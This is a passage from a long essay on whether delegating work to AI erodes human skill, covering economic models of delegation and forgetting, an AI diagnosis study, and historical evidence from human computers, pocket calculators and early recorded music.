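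People who miss the old work can also leave, taking their skills with them. In SThree's *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed "beyond recognition"* (2026), 16% of respondents said they had seen colleagues leave in the past year for this reason. The polling company YouGov surveyed 4,126 employees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan between July and September. The share of employees who left may be much lower than 16%, because when one person leaves a team of ten, all nine others can report it. Respondents were also guessing at their colleagues' reasons, and SThree, a workforce consultancy, benefits commercially if employers worry about keeping specialists.

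### People who only ever wanted the result

All this might suggest that people lose skills because they lose the desire to use them. The software developer Obie Fernandez, whom the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, does not fit that explanation easily. Fernandez writes that agents will seem beside the point to programmers who most enjoy the physical act of writing code. For him, typing code now "feels like a waste of my time", but he cares about the decisions around the code, and agents leave him with "judgment, tradeoffs, and intent".

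Nothing in this account suggests that Fernandez has become less motivated. He may persist with a difficult design for as long as he ever did, and he seems to enjoy his job at least as much. He may never have wanted to practise typing code for its own sake. He wrote code because it was the only way to get the program he wanted, and he got practice as a by-product. Once an agent could write the code, he stopped practising, but his motives stayed the same. The Finnish accountants may have been similar, since few people calculate depreciation for its own sake.

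An engineer at Anthropic had believed that they really enjoyed writing code, but decided after the work changed that "instead I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". The engineer may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or may have found a comfortable way of looking back on something they no longer do. An interview after the change can't show which explanation is right. A researcher would have needed to ask the same engineer before AI agents arrived.

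People can lose skills without losing motivation, and high job satisfaction is weak evidence that they are keeping their skills. The students in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment who planned their stories and left the writing to ChatGPT were among the more satisfied, yet they got no practice at drafting prose. Enjoyment of the process still helps to predict who will keep up a skill without being told to. A programmer who likes writing code may keep doing it by hand at weekends, but an employer who needs Fernandez to be able to write code by hand would have to give him a reason to practise.

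Fernandez wants to keep the judgment he developed over years of writing code. He has given up only the part he found tedious if that judgment lasts without practice, but if it fades, he could lose the part he values while enjoying his work as much as before.

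## When giving up a skill pays: models of delegation and forgetting

Fernandez could be better off even if some of his judgment fades, provided that agents let him produce much more. The outcome depends on how much the agents add to his output, how far his skill declines and how often he still needs it. In 2026 several groups of researchers put these quantities into equations. Most of the numbers in their models are assumptions, so the models cannot predict how much skill a programmer will lose, but they help to show which quantities matter.

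### Output and skill in one model

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker who hands part of a job to a tool. The worker's output at any moment is

*p* = (1 − *u*)*S* + (*a* + *bS* − *gu*)*u*

Here *S* is the worker's skill, measured by what they would produce without the tool, and *u* is the share of the work delegated to the tool. The term (1 − *u*)*S* is the work the person still does. The rest is the output from the delegated share. The tool's strength, *a*, is what it contributes regardless of who uses it. The term *bS* is what a skilled user adds, for example by asking better questions or catching mistakes. The term *gu* represents the diminishing returns that result from people delegating the easiest tasks first.

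Skill changes over time according to

d*S*/d*t* = *k*[*M*(1 − *u*) − *S*]

The left side is the rate at which skill changes. *M* is the worker's potential, the skill they would reach by doing everything themselves. Skill moves towards *M*(1 − *u*), and *k* sets the speed. Someone who delegates half the work therefore ends up with half their potential, and someone who delegates nine-tenths ends up with a tenth. Caosun and Aral usually set *k* at 0.3 a year. At that rate, a worker who stops delegating takes about 2.3 years to regain half of the skill they have lost.

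### A worked example

Suppose a worker has a potential of 1 and has reached it, so they produce 1 without the tool. They then delegate half the work permanently, with *b* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.3. If the tool's strength is 0.8, output is

at first: 0.5 × 1 + (0.8 + 0.4 − 0.15) × 0.5 = 1.025

in the long run: 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.8 + 0.2 − 0.15) × 0.5 = 0.675

The table compares this tool with a stronger one.

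| Tool strength | Output before the tool | Output at first | Output in the long run | Unassisted skill in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.025 | 0.675 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.375 | 1.025 | 0.5 |

With the weaker tool, output drops below its old level after about three months if *k* is 0.3. With the stronger tool, output falls from 1.375 but settles slightly above its old level, so giving up the skill is worthwhile in terms of output, although the worker can now do only half as much alone.

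That gain depends on having the tool. Without it, the worker produces only 0.5. If the tool is unavailable for a fraction *f* of the time, average long-run output is

(1 − *f*) × 1.025 + *f* × 0.5 = 1.025 − 0.525*f*

This falls to 1 when *f* is about 0.05, so the long-run gain disappears if the tool is unavailable for roughly two and a half weeks a year. Few companies would accept software that was down that often, but cases the tool can't handle also count as time without it. The calculation assumes that skill stays at 0.5. Working through an outage is also practice, and if the skill equation includes that practice, the worker keeps a little more skill and the break-even point rises from about 5% to about 17%.

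A worker free to choose would not stay at one-half. With the stronger tool, delegating everything would eventually produce 1.2, while delegating a sixth would produce 0.99, slightly less than using no tool. Because *b* is low, a little delegation reduces skill without adding much output. In Caosun and Aral's model, workers with values like these end up delegating everything or nothing, and the outcome can depend on their starting skill. In one of the paper's illustrations, workers who start below a third of their potential lose all their skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential with the same tool.

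### The augmentation trap

A worker may reasonably accept lower output later in exchange for higher output now. The acceptable loss depends on the discount rate, *r*, which measures how quickly future output loses importance to the person deciding. Caosun and Aral assign a rate of 0.10 a year to a worker planning a ten-year career and 0.33 to a manager who expects to stay three years.

The trade-off is easiest to see when *b* = 1, so that the tool helps skilled and unskilled workers equally. Delegating some of the work is then worthwhile if *a* is above *kM*/(*r* + *k*), but long-run output exceeds its old level only if *a* is above (2*r* + *k*)*M*/(*r* + *k*), as long as the worker does not delegate everything. With *M* = 1 and *k* = 0.3, the worker would adopt any tool with *a* above 0.75 but would lose output in the long run unless *a* was above 1.25. For the manager, the range of tools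 that are worth adopting but reduce long-run output is wider, from about 0.47 to 1.53.

This becomes a problem for the worker when the manager decides how much to delegate. In another illustration, where *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 1.3, the delegation share settles at 0.26 and the worker's skill at 0.75 if the manager chooses, compared with 0.14 and 0.86 if the worker does. The manager benefits from the early rise in output and has left by the time the worker's skill has fallen, but the worker takes the lower skill to the next job.

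Caosun and Aral call a deployment an augmentation trap if the worker's lifetime payoff, valued at the worker's own discount rate, is lower than if the tool had never arrived. For the three-year manager, solving the equations with the same values (and *g* = 1) gives a lifetime payoff about 0.7% higher than without the tool, compared with 2.5% higher if the worker had chosen the share. The deployment becomes a trap if the manager's horizon is shorter than about two and a half years. A manager who looked only one year ahead would choose a share of 0.37 and leave the worker about 4% worse off over a career.

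The trap is easier to fall into if skill has value outside the job, for example if a programmer can use it on side projects or to find another employer. In the same example, if that outside value is only about 4% of what the skill produces at work, even the three-year manager leaves the worker worse off than without the tool.

In these calculations, the worker's payoff is their output. An employee on a fixed salary might gain little from the early rise in output and still lose skill, so the trap could be worse than it is in the model. It could also be milder, because the model includes only one skill. A programmer who writes less code may become better at designing systems or checking an agent's work, and employers may pay for that instead.

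### Why output figures cannot reveal the trap

In the worked example, output rises at first with both tools, so a manager cannot tell from the first few months which one will raise output in the long run. Waiting may not reveal the loss of skill either, because improvements in the tool can offset it. If the tool's strength rises from 0.8 to 1.5 while the worker's skill halves, output is 1.025 at both the start and the end. Caosun and Aral therefore recommend testing people without the tool.

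Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks the tool does not cover, and the number of such tasks keeps shrinking. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it no longer has enough seniors. The loss reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The firm's capacity to do work the tool does not cover falls much more, by 41% to 79%. The dates depend on an assumed adoption curve and a guess about how quickly AI learns from experts, so they are not forecasts to plan by. But the scenario illustrates how a firm's accounts could look healthy for years while its ability to work without the tool declined.

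### The value of a human fallback

Caosun and Aral's equations contain no term for tool failures. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) includes failures and separates the AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). In this model, when workers are less productive than the AI, keeping them involved reduces output now but preserves skill that the firm needs when the AI fails.

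If workers cannot change employers, the value of their future skill to the firm depends on how often the AI will fail. The firm therefore has more reason to let skills decline if the AI starts to fail half as often, but not if it only performs better when it works. The firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because raising them to a useful level costs the least.

Reliability also makes skill harder to maintain, which is Bainbridge's irony in mathematical form. In this model, the share of work that must pass through the worker to keep their skill constant is

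share needed = erosion rate ÷ (learning rate × failure rate + erosion rate)

Singh and colleagues illustrate their model with an erosion rate of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.5. At those rates, the firm would have to keep the worker involved in 57% of the work to preserve the skill when the AI fails 45% of the time. That share rises to 92% when the AI fails 5% of the time and 98% when it fails 1% of the time, even though the firm would then almost never use the skill.

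That result depends on how people learn. Singh and colleagues assume that workers learn most from a mixture of successes and failures, but also test other assumptions. If people learned whenever the AI was working, at the same rate of 0.5, the share needed would stay at 38% however reliable the tool became. The colonoscopy studies do not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

The firm's priorities can change when workers are free to leave. If employers all pay similar wages, they can attract workers by offering jobs that build skills. This works best for workers slightly less skilled than the AI, since involving them reduces output less and extra skill raises their future wages more. Firms can therefore shift practice from the least skilled workers to the most skilled of those the AI outperforms. But if workers give little weight to how much a job will teach them, firms invest less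 in their skills than they would if nobody could leave, because another employer may get the benefit.

An unreliable tool can also reduce output without any loss of skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a model in which people put in less effort as the AI's good answers improve. If the AI still fails as often, they have done less of the work themselves when it does, and under some conditions this lowers output by more than the better answers raise it. The Polish doctors may have relied on help that was sometimes missing, so their possible lapse is more like this than like forgetting.

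### How early habits persist

In the models above, a manager or worker chooses how much to delegate or how much effort to put in. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), a learner instead adjusts by trial and error, delegating more when the AI does better than they do alone and less when it does worse. The learner's skill grows with practice and fades with delegation.

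If the learner always delegated the same share of the work, their skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. When the share changes in response to results, there are two stable outcomes. Depending on their starting skill and habits, the learner either becomes highly skilled and stops delegating, or delegates everything and loses the skill.

For example, suppose perfect performance is 1, the AI's skill is 0.5, and forgetting is twice as strong as learning. A learner whose skill is also 0.5 is at a tipping point when they delegate a third of the work. If they delegate slightly more, their skill declines, the AI looks better by comparison, and they delegate more still. If they delegate slightly less, they improve until they no longer want help. If the AI's skill is 0.8, a learner who matches it reaches the tipping point when they delegate only a ninth of the work. Better AI therefore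 makes it easier to slip into the low-skill outcome.

This would give employers a reason to delay AI access for beginners, even if they planned to allow it later. Two trainees with similar ability could end up with very different levels of skill because one used the tool more in their first month. But people in the model care only about which method gives the better result. A real trainee who enjoys debugging might keep practising even when the AI is better. Huang and Vishnoi say they built the model to study possible patterns and did not fit it to data on real people.

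### Knowledge that nobody owns

People can also lose knowledge they share. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, from knowledge of a particular situation, such as how much risk one investor can bear. People need both to make good decisions, and often acquire them together.

A summary of that paper, Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), gives the example of a software engineer who diagnoses a rare bug. The engineer's main benefit is a working system, while a public explanation of the fix mostly helps other people. If an AI supplies the fix, the engineer has less reason to work out the cause and nobody writes the explanation, so everyone has less to learn from even though no individual made a bad choice.

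General knowledge also makes individual learning more worthwhile, so the decline can reinforce itself. In the model, if a community's stock of knowledge falls below a critical level, people learn less and the stock shrinks until none is left. A sufficiently accurate AI can cause this however much knowledge the community starts with. Moderately accurate AI may therefore leave people better off in the long run than very accurate AI. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting the accuracy of AI recommendations, but they also find that better ways of pooling human knowledge always help. In professions with compulsory training, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it, because people cannot cut their learning as sharply.

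*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured. It also criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption is a serious weakness, since AI already helps scientists design proteins. However, Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to AI that generates knowledge without human effort. In that version, some knowledge survives a collapse, but people may still end up with less than before.

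New questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, fell from more than 200,000 a month at their peak in 2014 to about 1,400 in July 2026, according to figures that Catrinescu collects. The decline fits the model's prediction that people stop contributing, but it began before language models arrived. Many of the questions people no longer post may also have been answered already, and the figures do not show that programmers collectively know less.

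### Whether the human is still needed

Most of these results depend on whether a practised human can still do something the tool cannot. In Caosun and Aral's model, full delegation eventually produces *a* − *g*, because the worker has no skill left. If that exceeds *M*, the output of a fully skilled person working alone, the employer gains from complete deskilling as long as the tool keeps working. If it is less, the employer eventually loses. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the low-skill outcome is worse only because someone who kept practising would have overtaken the AI.

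This assumption can quickly become doubtful, as it has in medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes a system that imitates a panel of doctors and was tested on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system got 85% right, and 21 generalist doctors got 19.9%.

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that the doctors in the comparison had no access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They would presumably have done better with them. But even if these aids had doubled their score to 40%, the AI would still have been right more than twice as often.

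One reason for doctors to keep their skills is to catch the AI's mistakes, but their reviews could also introduce errors. Out of 100 such cases, the AI would get 15 wrong. If a doctor with a score of 40% reviewed every answer and corrected 40% of those mistakes, that would fix six. The review would do more harm than good if the doctor also wrongly overruled more than six of the AI's 85 correct answers, or about 7%. The overall scores do not show how often doctors are right when the AI is wrong. If doctors tend to fail on the same cases as the AI, they would correct fewer than six.

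The case for doctors as a fallback also looks weak when judged by average accuracy. If the AI were unavailable for 1% of these cases, a doctor who diagnosed 40% of that 1% correctly would add one correct diagnosis for every 250 cases. But an average gives every failure the same weight, even though the doctor's skill may matter a great deal to a patient who arrives during an outage, and one failure in an aircraft can kill everyone on board. Models that add up output therefore suit the Finnish accountants better than pilots.

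The study covers only part of a doctor's job. Simulated patients don't have to be examined or persuaded to accept treatment, and generalists would refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist. The study gives hospitals a reason to doubt that they need generalists to diagnose rare diseases unaided, but does not show that hospitals can do without doctors' other skills.

The decision also depends on timing, because a hospital that trains doctors for ten years has to guess what AI will be able to do by the end. If AI can safely do the work alone by then, some of the training will have been unnecessary. If it can't, a hospital that trained too few doctors will be unable to replace the missing skills quickly. Training too few seems the worse mistake wherever failures are dangerous, which is a reason to preserve more skill than the average figures would justify.

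### Which numbers researchers have measured

Experiments have measured how much some tools raise output soon after people start using them. The models also depend on several other quantities, most of which researchers have assumed rather than measured.

| Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tool strength, *a* | Caosun and Aral have no direct measure |
| Gain from the user's skill, *b* | A rough indicator for whole occupations |
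| Diminishing returns, *g* | Assumed |
| Speed of learning and forgetting, *k* | Assumed, though experiments have measured forgetting for simpler skills |
| Skill kept at each delegation share | Assumed to be proportional to practice |
| Manager's and worker's horizons | Assumed |
| How far people cut their learning effort as AI improves | Not measured |
| How fast AI absorbs experts' judgment | Not measured |

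To estimate *b*, Caosun and Aral used ratings of how much judgment an occupation requires. The ratings separated three studies in which AI helped less skilled workers more from two in which it helped skilled workers more. This result is encouraging, but it rests on only five studies and tests only who gains at first, not whether anyone later loses skill.

The usual value of *k* may be too low for some skills. It implies that someone who delegates everything loses half their skill in 2.3 years, but researchers found that accuracy in movement skills falls by half in six and a half months, which would make *k* about 1.3. Professionals with decades of experience may forget more slowly. The basic model also uses the same rate for learning and forgetting, although people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

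The assumption that skill is proportional to practice matters more. It implies that a pilot who flies by hand for 5% of the time keeps only 5% of their potential, which is hard to believe, since the airline pilots in the simulator flew fairly well by hand with little practice. Caosun and Aral show that their main result does not need this exact assumption. A small amount of delegation raises output at first but lowers it in the long run if

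0 < immediate gain < value of skill × skill eventually lost

where each quantity is per unit of delegation. For the weaker tool in the worked example, the immediate gain is 0.2 per unit and the eventual cost is 1, so delegation does not pay. If a little practice were enough to preserve most of the skill, the cost might be only 0.1, and the same delegation would pay.

None of the models is evidence that deskilling is permanent. In Caosun and Aral's equations, skill returns when the worker resumes practice. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, find conditions under which AI could cause an irreversible decline in human abilities, but acknowledge that this "remains a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

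Caosun and Aral propose randomly varying how intensively workers in a firm use AI and testing them without it every six months. Such an experiment could show whether someone who delegates half their work loses half their skill or keeps nearly all of it. That would do more to settle whether delegation is worthwhile than another measurement of how much faster people work with AI.

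## Mental arithmetic after the calculator

Such an experiment would take years, so people who want an answer sooner often point to the pocket calculator, which went on sale in the 1970s. They argue that people became worse at arithmetic when calculators took it over but lost nothing important, so they will lose nothing important by handing other skills to AI. Each claim needs checking, starting with what happened to the people who did arithmetic for a living.

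### People who calculated for a living

Until the mid-twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person. Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017) describes Edwin Dunkin, who became a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged 17. On his first day he worked from eight in the morning until eight at night, calculating positions of Mercury on printed forms.

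When calculating machines arrived around 1930 at the Nautical Almanac, which published astronomical tables for British sailors, it initially hired more people and spent more money. Closely supervised, lower-paid operators, including about half a dozen unmarried women, replaced the "old-time highly-paid computers", many of whom had worked at home. Under the old system, the superintendent told one man to calculate the Moon's transits and received the finished tables four or five months later. With machines, six or seven people shared the task and needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing the work took 20 to 30% of the whole calculation, but the new methods were at least 20% cheaper.

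Braverman would have recognised this as job deskilling, because the supervisor took over the planning and the operators carried out small steps. The work still tired them, because they had to concentrate on figures for hours. Daston argues that the machines mostly moved the mental burden of calculation from some people to others.

Things went better for some of the human computers at Langley, an American aeronautics laboratory that later became part of NASA. Langley hired five women in 1935 to take over calculations from its engineers, and had trained about 400 by 1946 (McLennan and Gainer, 2012, *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*). The engineers had therefore handed much of their arithmetic to other people before electronic computers could do it. When those machines arrived, the women began programming them. Christine Darden, who joined as a computer in 1967, grew frustrated at not being promoted,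 moved into research on sonic booms and became an engineer. McLennan and Gainer don't count how many others made such a move. Most of the women at Langley had degrees, so they were better prepared for other work than someone who knew only how to work an adding machine.

Clerical work has also survived the automation of its arithmetic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* reports about 1.5 million such jobs in the United States in 2025 and projects a 6% fall by 2035. The occupation is still large half a century after the pocket calculator, presumably because adding up figures was only part of the job.

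These histories describe what became of the work, but they include no tests of whether former computers could still calculate. A contest in the 1890s gives a hint of how good daily practice had made people who calculated at work. The psychologist Alfred Binet had a calculating prodigy compete with four cashiers from a Paris department store, who were used to adding up prices in their heads. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying by small numbers, but the prodigy won when the numbers were longer.

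### Calculators in the classroom

Most experiments on whether calculators harm arithmetic took place in schools. In 1986 Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 research reports and found that using calculators alongside normal teaching improved pupils' paper-and-pencil skills in every grade except the fourth, when children are about nine or ten.

In *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, Ellington (2000) updated this work with 53 later studies, and published a version of the analysis in 2003. In tests without calculators, low-ability pupils and average high-school students improved at arithmetic on paper. Average younger pupils and high-ability pupils were no better or worse. Problem solving improved in all grades.

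Calculators considerably improved pupils' computation when the test allowed them, but left it little changed when the test did not. Loveless (2004), in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*, reports an average gain of 0.43 standard deviations in 13 studies that allowed calculators in the test and 0.03 in 15 that did not. Loveless also notes that fewer than a fifth of the studies in Ellington's later analysis involved children in fourth grade or below, the years when schools teach basic arithmetic. That gap is serious because Hembree and Dessart found the exception in fourth grade.

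Some projects did more than add calculators to ordinary lessons. In an English project that began in 1986, children had calculators from the age of six and did not learn the standard written methods. Foxman and Duffin, in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, report that the children's mental arithmetic developed along with their calculator use. An Australian project that compared its pupils with others who had no calculators got similar results. But the teachers had agreed to take part, received support and changed how they taught. Foxman and Duffin conclude that these projects show what calculators can do under good conditions, and that a school that simply hands them out may not get the same result.

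### Weaker arithmetic among students

Students nevertheless became worse at arithmetic. *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* (LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie, 2017) reports that the speed and accuracy with which students solve problems such as 34 + 17 fell by 25 to 40% over 20 years. It also reports that Canadian students' fluency (combined speed and accuracy) in 2010 was about half what it had been in the early 1990s.

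The article does not explain why one figure is a fall of half and the other a fall of 25 to 40%. The smaller figure comes from several studies in Canada and Northern Ireland, so the larger one may come from a single set of scores that fell unusually steeply. The raw scores that LeFevre gave to University Affairs, a Canadian magazine, support the lower end of the range. Students solved an average of 80 problems in a fixed time in 1990 and 60 in 2005, a fall of 25%. The average would have had to fall to 40 by 2010 to reach half its original level. That is possible, since scores at another Canadian university fell faster in the later period. First-year psychology students there answered 80 questions correctly in 1984, 73 in 2004 and 56 a few years later.

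In Northern Ireland, Mulhern and Wylie's *Changing levels of numeracy and other core mathematical skills among psychology undergraduates* (2004) compared students who started in 1992 and 2002 on a test that included algebra, graphs, probability and estimation as well as calculation. According to LeFevre and colleagues, the average score fell from 53% to 41%. Psychology students scored 46% in 2013, so the decline in overall scores may have partly reversed, although performance on a set of calculation questions had deteriorated markedly since the 1980s. In the Republic of Ireland, Faulkner, Hannigan and Gill's *Trends in the mathematical competency of university entrants in Ireland* (2010) also found a significant decline among 5,949 students who entered the University of Limerick between 1998 and 2008.

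University students' average scores are hard to compare over time, because the average can drop when universities admit a larger share of young people, even if students of a given ability do as well as before. Mulhern and Wylie mention that access to universities was widening at the time.

Random samples of American schoolchildren have taken a national test with nearly the same content since 1973. Loveless picked out its arithmetic questions and found that skills generally rose in the 1980s and fell in the 1990s. On fractions, 17-year-olds got 67% of answers right in 1982, 76% in 1990 and 56% in 1999. Nine-year-olds got better at adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing in the 1980s and worse at all four in the 1990s. Older pupils, however, kept getting better at percentages. Some of these results depend on only two or three questions, but they make it hard to blame the whole decline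 on changes in who goes to university.

All these comparisons are between different people at different times. They are evidence that people failed to learn mental arithmetic, but they do not show whether a bookkeeper who was quick at sums in 1970 became slow after buying a calculator.

### Why the trials and the trends disagree

The classroom trials and the long-term decline can both be right, because researchers usually kept the teaching the same for pupils with and without calculators. That is the correct way to find out what the device does by itself. But a calculator can also reduce skill by persuading people that practice is no longer worth the time:

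total effect = effect with practice unchanged + effect of the practice people drop

Suppose a class does 100 sums a week by hand and scores 80% on a test without calculators. A researcher gives the pupils calculators for some other lessons, keeps the 100 sums and finds that they still score 80%. The school then decides that sums matter less now that everyone has a calculator, and cuts them to 40 a week. Ten years later, its pupils score 60%. The trial correctly showed that calculators did no harm when pupils kept practising, but it could not detect the 20-point loss that came from doing fewer sums.

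Most of the trials were also too short to show what happens after practice stops. Ellington had too little data to judge whether pupils retained their skills, and could not analyse whether they could apply them to new kinds of problem.

Schools did reduce practice, though not only because of calculators. In 1989 the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended less emphasis on paper-and-pencil calculation, and nearly every state modelled its curriculum on the council's standards. Loveless's figures start to fall after this change. Calculators were already common in shops and homes by the end of the 1970s, so if their presence were enough to reduce skill, the decline should have started sooner.

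Young children also did not use calculators much in class. NCES's *Calculators and Computers*, a set of official American figures from the early 1990s, shows that teachers let only 3% of fourth-graders use calculators freely and never asked 47% to use one in mathematics lessons. The nine-year-olds who got worse at arithmetic in that decade had probably not used calculators in many lessons.

But the curriculum and the calculator are hard to separate, because the council's 1989 standards also recommended calculators from the first years of school. One reason people gave for cutting back on drill was that a machine could do the sums. In 1987 a teacher quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* said of pupils with calculators, "It frees them to think about how you go about solving the problem." People now make the same case for letting agents write code.

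In Canada, the dates fit the curriculum explanation less well. LeFevre and colleagues point to reforms in many provinces in the late 1990s, which added topics such as geometry and data and left teachers less time for practising number facts. But their students were 18 to 24, so even the youngest tested in 2005 had turned ten by about 1997. Most of them must have learned basic arithmetic before the reforms, yet their scores were already a quarter lower. Teachers may have changed their methods before the official curriculum did, or calculators may have had an effect of their own.

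LeFevre and colleagues also found that the decline in fluency correlated with the age at which students said they had started using a calculator. This is the most direct evidence against calculators, but it is ambiguous. Students born later would have started using calculators younger and also had different lessons, and weaker pupils may have been given calculators earlier because they were struggling. In 1982 an official committee on mathematics teaching in England recommended that low attainers use calculators for all but the simplest sums. But surveys in both England and the United States found that stronger pupils generally had more experience with calculators, which would push the correlation the other way.

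Comparisons between countries do not establish whether calculators weaken arithmetic skills. Foxman and Duffin describe a 1991 study in which Korea and Switzerland, which kept calculators out of class until late in secondary school, did very well, while England and the United States, which allowed them, scored poorly in number work. But France and the Soviet Union also had good results without a ban, and England's number scores were already low in 1981, before calculators were generally available in its schools.

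### Whether the loss mattered

Daston writes that mental calculation has almost disappeared as a widespread practice. LeFevre and colleagues argue that this loss matters because remembering an answer takes less attention than working it out. A student solving an algebra problem may need to know that 7 × 8 = 56. If they remember it, they can keep thinking about the algebra. If they have to build it up from 7 × 7 plus another seven, they use some of the limited mental space that was holding the rest of the problem, and may lose their place. On simple divisions such as 48 ÷ 6, students remembered the answer only about 40% of the time and otherwise worked it out or guessed.

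*The Hierarchical Relations Among Mathematical Competencies*, a study of 236 undergraduates, found the pattern we would expect if this argument were right. Skill at addition and subtraction predicted skill at multiplication and division, which predicted skill with fractions, which predicted skill at algebra. But people who are good at one kind of mathematics tend to be good at others for many reasons, such as having liked the subject as children, so the study does not show that drilling sums would improve anyone's algebra. A calculator might also free the same attention, since it supplies 56 without any effort, but it would do so less well than memory because the student has to stop and type, and may not notice that 56 is useful before looking it up.

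The reply to LeFevre is that more people can now do mathematics. Someone who could never manage long division can work out the interest on a loan or run a statistical test. Ellington's results partly support this, because pupils taught with calculators solved problems better even without them. Robert Mann, a physicist quoted in University Affairs, noticed a similar shift among his students. Those he taught a decade earlier were strong in technique and weaker on concepts, but "now, they know what to do but they don't know how to do it".

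Canada's international results seemed to support this reply at the time. Around 2010, its 15-year-olds came fifth among 30 countries in tests of how well they could apply mathematics, while its university students were getting slower at arithmetic. Two of the researchers worried about arithmetic told the magazine that such tests do not correlate with basic fluency. If so, the results are not evidence that fluency is fine, but they do suggest that young people can do a useful kind of mathematics without much fluency.

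Tramonte and Emery (2026) report that the typical 15-year-old's proficiency has fallen in every Canadian province, by the equivalent of 2.1 to 4.8 years of learning. They estimate that about 66,000 fewer young people a year are ready to study science, engineering or mathematics than if the share had stayed at its 2009 level. Calculators are unlikely to be the main cause, because they had been common for decades by 2009 and the pandemic has closed schools since then. But the claim that people gave up arithmetic skill in return for better mathematics holds only if the improvement lasts, and in Canada it has not.

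The harm also seems to depend on what a person knows before the tool arrives. In a 2008 study, Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had third-graders spend one class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out the answers and others read them from a calculator, then all took a test. Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* reports that the calculator made no difference to children who already knew some multiplication facts, but those who knew few did worse after using it. One lesson is too short to show whether the more knowledgeable children would have lost their skill after years of relying on a calculator. But the result suggests that it matters whether people learn a skill before using the tool, and that programmers who learned to code before agents arrived are a poor guide to how beginners will fare.

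### Where the comparison with AI fails

A calculator that receives the right instructions almost never gives a wrong answer, whereas generative AI sometimes does. The number of mistakes that slip through depends on both the tool and the person:

unnoticed mistakes = tool's error rate × (1 − share of errors the person notices)

If the tool is never wrong, there are no mistakes to miss, however poor the person's skill. If it is wrong 5% of the time, someone who notices 80% of its errors will miss mistakes in 1% of all answers, while someone who notices only 20% will miss them in 4%.

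LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, rigged an on-screen calculator to test how often people notice wrong answers. In the first experiment, it added 15% to the answers to two of six problems, so that 1,994 − 1,942 came to 60 instead of 52. Only 21% of the students who used it on that problem overrode the answer or retyped the calculation, and 7% did so on a harder division. In the second experiment, the calculator added 120%. Some students saw the subtraction as a question about the age of someone's grandmother, which came out as 114. The share of students who reacted rose to 61% on that problem but only 15% on the division. In a third experiment, offering gift cards for good performance improved students' scores on other questions but did not make them significantly more suspicious.

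The students had good reason to trust a calculator, and people who know that AI makes mistakes may be more careful with it. In all three experiments, students with better numeracy were more likely to notice the errors, which supports keeping some skill for checking. But the numeracy tests mainly measured whether students understood numbers rather than how fast they could add. Someone may be able to lose speed at mental arithmetic and still notice an implausible answer, such as a grandmother's age of 114.

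A calculator also does only one step of a problem. The user has to decide which numbers to divide by which, and the machine cannot correct a bad choice. In their second experiment, LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25², which is negative because the minus sign applies after the squaring. The calculator worked properly on this problem, yet only 7 of 120 students got it right. Most of the others squared 5.25 and gave a positive answer. Nurses face the same difficulty when they work out drug doses. One study in the review *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* found that students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more errors in setting up the problem, though a later replication found no significant difference.

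This limitation has protected part of people's skill, because they still practise choosing a method every time they use a calculator. Generative AI can take the problem as written, choose the method and carry it out, although it sometimes chooses wrongly. Many of the Turkish students gave their chatbot whole problems in this way. Similarly, a programmer who describes a fault to an agent and accepts its repair has delegated the diagnosis as well as writing the code.

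## Musicians after recorded sound

Recorded music looks like a closer precedent than the calculator for an agent that takes on an entire task, because a record supplies the whole performance, while a calculator's user still decides which sum to do. Pessimists point out that recordings put thousands of skilled players out of work within a few years. Optimists answer that people still learn instruments, that the best players are more accurate than their predecessors, and that almost anyone can now hear them.

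Both sides can be right, because jobs for musicians, the skill of professionals and the skill of amateurs did not all change in the same way. Jobs collapsed where recordings could directly replace live players. The professionals who remained probably became more accurate. Amateur playing may have declined, but the surviving figures are too poor to show whether it did.

### The end of the cinema orchestra

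Silent films needed live music. James Kraft's *Stage to Studio* (1996), the main history of American musicians in this period, estimates that about a quarter of professional instrumentalists worked in cinemas by 1928, according to the H-Soz-Kult review *A New Sound of Music*. Another reviewer, Brooks (1997), found many errors in Kraft's account of the early record industry but thought they did not affect the labour history.

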